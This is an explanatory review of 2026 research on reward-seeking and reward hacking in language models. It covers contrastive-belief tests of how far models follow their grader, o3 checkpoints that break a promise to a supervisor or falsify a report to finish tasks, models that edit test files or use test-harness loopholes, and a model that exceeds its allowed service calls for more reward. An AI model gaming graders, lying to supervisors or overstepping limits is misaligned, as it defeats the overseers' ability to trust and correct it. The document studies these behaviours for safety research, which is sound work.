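*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measures reward-seeking by how strongly a model's beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment. Under this definition, a model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking.

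In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

A prompt in which the user and the grader want different things is a poor general test of whether a model pursues reward, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 concluded that such a conflict was a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. It may have done this because it cares about users, or because it guessed that the real grader wanted it to.

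The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of blog posts, memos, news stories and other documents about a fictional situation. In one version, OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The researchers then trained the model under test on these documents as ordinary text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how any AI responds, so the model can't imitate a response from them.

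The researchers found in early trials that a single belief isn't enough. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wants to help users might conclude that users like whatever graders reward.

The solution was to set the grader against another authority and train two copies of the model on opposite facts. Write f for a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f for its opposite, explicit loops. G is the grader, D is the other authority, and R is the share of a copy's programs that have feature f. The measure is

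$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

For example, suppose one copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and uses comprehensions 90 percent of the time. The other copy learns the reverse and uses them 20 percent of the time. The gap is 70 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. The method is similar to the reward side-channel test, but it changes a belief stored in the weights instead of a reward in the input.

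Højmark and colleagues used three coding style choices that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it has little relevance to a coding model.

They first tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, after training one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority the model was trained to please. For instance, the model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users. On the three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original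 gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the check had failed.

### The rise during o3's training

The researchers then tested four checkpoints of o3, saved at successive stages of one RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 separate copies, one for every combination of two authorities, a style and a direction.

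The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply learned the documents better, which should have widened those gaps too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on one task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

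Style is harmless, so the researchers also tested whether the model would be dishonest to finish a task. In their main test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to complete its task, but to get administrator rights it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse | Gap |
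|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For their averages, the researchers compare the logarithms of the odds, because differences in percentages can mislead near 0 and 100. The odds of breaking the promise were nearly 70 times as high in one copy as in the other for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. A second task, in which the model can falsify a report to a regulator, gave the same pattern.

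Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the 87 percent copy. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore made little difference, while those about a grader that rewards honesty stopped most of the lying. This could be good news, since a belief was enough to make the model honest, but the model might become dishonest again as soon as it believed that the grader no longer rewarded honesty.

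These results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and none of the checkpoints had gone through the safety training that a released model would. The method also took many attempts to get working, so a small gap in another model could mean that the model hadn't learned the content of its documents.

### Habits and pursued rewards

A model can hack without thinking about reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds a marker that makes the test program skip a difficult test. Training could make this a fixed habit, like the DoorKey agent's rule about dropping keys. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may never hack, because it can earn reward from a well-designed grader by doing good work.

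The contrastive test can distinguish pursuing reward from a habit of skipping tests, because that habit gives a model no reason to change its quotation marks. Redwood Research had trained two models by RL on coding tasks, and both had learned to get past the unit tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the originals the same documents, which mention none of the exploits. The average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions was as follows.

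| Model | Original | After training that rewarded hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The gpt-oss model evidently learned something broader than how to edit test files. The evidence for Kimi is weaker. Redwood Research had the impression that Kimi absorbed its training less, which fits the smaller change. Kimi is also not an OpenAI model, so it may not treat a grader described in documents about OpenAI as its own.

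### Approval as an end or a means

Even a gap of 86 points doesn't show that a model values reward for its own sake. One model might want only the grader's approval, while another might want to keep its present goals and expect a low score to lead to retraining. Either model would write comprehensions if taught that the grader prefers them, and loops if taught the reverse. Both would have the same gap, because it is calculated from what they write, regardless of motive. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking to include both motives.

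If models believed that the grader could no longer cause them to be retrained, those that want its approval for its own sake would still seek it, while those that want it only to avoid retraining would not. The latter might also try to influence their training in other ways, and Jang, Falck and colleagues examined in 2026 whether models can do this by strategically changing how they explore.

A model with neither goal could also show a large gap if it followed a broad rule such as "write what graders like", so the test rules out only narrow habits.

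Written reasoning gives some further evidence. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in about three transcripts out of ten and took actions aimed at it in about four. But a model can write about the grader out of habit, or act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues also report that when Anthropic suppressed an internal signal of grader awareness in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The signal was therefore affecting the model's actions, but it is still unclear what the model was using it for.

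### Knowing about an exploit before using it

If RL teaches a model about its grader, that knowledge might appear before the model starts hacking. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such knowledge while training open models, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three loopholes. A solution could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program before a test could fail, or add a file that changes how the tests run. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether the solutions worked.

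The researchers call what the model learns PRIME, after their paper's title, and divide it into three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the test program will accept it, and explaining how to exploit the difference. At regular intervals they showed the model fixed solutions and asked about all three. Two other language models graded its answers.

The abilities appeared in that order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, in at least a quarter of solutions, began around step 164. At step 40, the model called 82 percent of its cheats correct solutions. By step 200, it called 14 percent correct and acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong.

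The answers helped predict hacking. Some checkpoints hacked in fewer than 5 percent of solutions but showed all three abilities on many of the fixed cheats. Twenty steps later, those checkpoints hacked in 37 percent of solutions. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of solutions but scored low on the questions reached only 25 percent.

At step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued its training with different rewards, without informing it of the change. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking shifted to the third, and the model's ability to explain that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before its behaviour changed. When they switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40 percent to 3 percent, but the score for the three abilities hardly changed. After 80 steps with the complete tests, they brought the faulty tests back, and sustained hacking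 returned within 22 steps.

During the phase of honest training, the model could still fool the faulty tests but almost never did, so having these abilities isn't the same as pursuing reward. Beigi and colleagues point out that a model can use the same knowledge to write code that satisfies both the tests and the task. The quick return of hacking fits a model that does whatever currently earns reward, but it fits a suppressed habit just as well, because training can revive an old behaviour faster than it can produce a new one.

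The researchers found stronger evidence that the knowledge matters by removing the directions in the network's activity that correspond to the three abilities. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a test program fell only from 61 to 59 percent. But solutions that failed even the faulty tests became more common, so the removal may have disrupted everything the model does with those tests in mind, including honest work.

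### When the shortcut pays more

In those experiments the reward was a bad measure of the work. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied tasks where it can be a good one and training still teaches the model to break the rules. Write τ for one complete run at a task, V(τ) for its reward and C for the set of runs that respect the stated rules. In every task the model can finish the job within the rules, but

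$$\max_{\tau\in C}V(\tau)<\max_{\tau\notin C}V(\tau),$$

so some way of breaking them earns more than any way of keeping them.

In one task, the model completes computing jobs and is allowed a limited number of calls to an outside service, but nothing stops it from exceeding the limit. More calls get more jobs done. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a reward for completed work. After training, the model broke the rules and earned more reward than any honest attempt could in 70.8 percent of attempts, up from 12.5 percent. The amount of genuine work also rose, from 0.675 to 0.908 on a scale where 1 is full completion, so someone who looked only at the work would have concluded that the model had improved.

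A second task is more informative about what the model was learning to raise. In it, the model repairs software and publishes a report, and the reward depends on the report. After training, the reported score came close to its maximum while the real repairs got worse. A model aiming for good repairs would not have let them get worse to raise the score. But the outer loop's selection is enough to explain this result, and Shen didn't test whether the model had any concept of a grader.

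The model learned to take shortcuts even when they were uncommon in training. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, the model gained reward by breaking the rules in 18.8 percent of attempts on the outside-service task, compared with 81.3 percent after the same amount of training on only such tasks. After a total of 128 updates on the mixture, the rate reached 97.9 percent, so a developer who checked early would have underestimated the problem.

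Shen also tried subtracting 1 from the reward after any violation. In theory this works whenever the penalty is larger than the extra reward from the shortcut. A model trained this way from the start made no profitable violations in 48 attempts. It used more calls to the outside service when its allowance went up, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid the service. In one pair of runs, it made 9 calls under the tight limit and 17 under the looser one, without breaking either. For a model that had already learned the shortcuts, the penalty removed only part of the problem.

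The effect of such a penalty on a reward-seeking model is harder to judge. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change what a model believes about the grader without changing its tendency to follow the grader. Shen's model followed the rules more often on new tasks where permissions and approvals changed partway through, which suggests it had learned more than where the penalties were. But a model that expected the same penalty on those tasks would also have followed the rules.

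### Models that are slow to hack

RL does not inevitably produce reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce it on purpose. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and the problem descriptions included hints that made each exploit possible to work out. They tried many variations, including giving feedback after a first attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that an incomplete set of tests had missed.

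Beigi and colleagues' model also came from the Qwen family, and it was hacking regularly after 164 steps. The exploits may explain the difference. A model has many chances to find the same trick and be rewarded for it when three loopholes work on every problem, but few when 26 kinds are spread over different problems. This is only a guess, because the models and training settings also differed.

EleutherAI then skipped the discovery stage and trained models directly on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit. When asked to look for exploits, the largest Qwen 3 model and the smaller GPT-OSS model each found about 35 percent of 13 other kinds they had never seen. GPT-OSS was more inclined to hack without that request, exploiting about 25 percent of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent.

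This fits the finding that the original gpt-oss-120b already sided with the grader before it was trained to hack. A model with this tendency might generalize from a few examples of cheating, while another learns them as separate tricks. Running the contrastive test on EleutherAI's two models could check this. If GPT-OSS learned only a wider set of habits, its grader gap should be about the same before and after training on the 371 examples.
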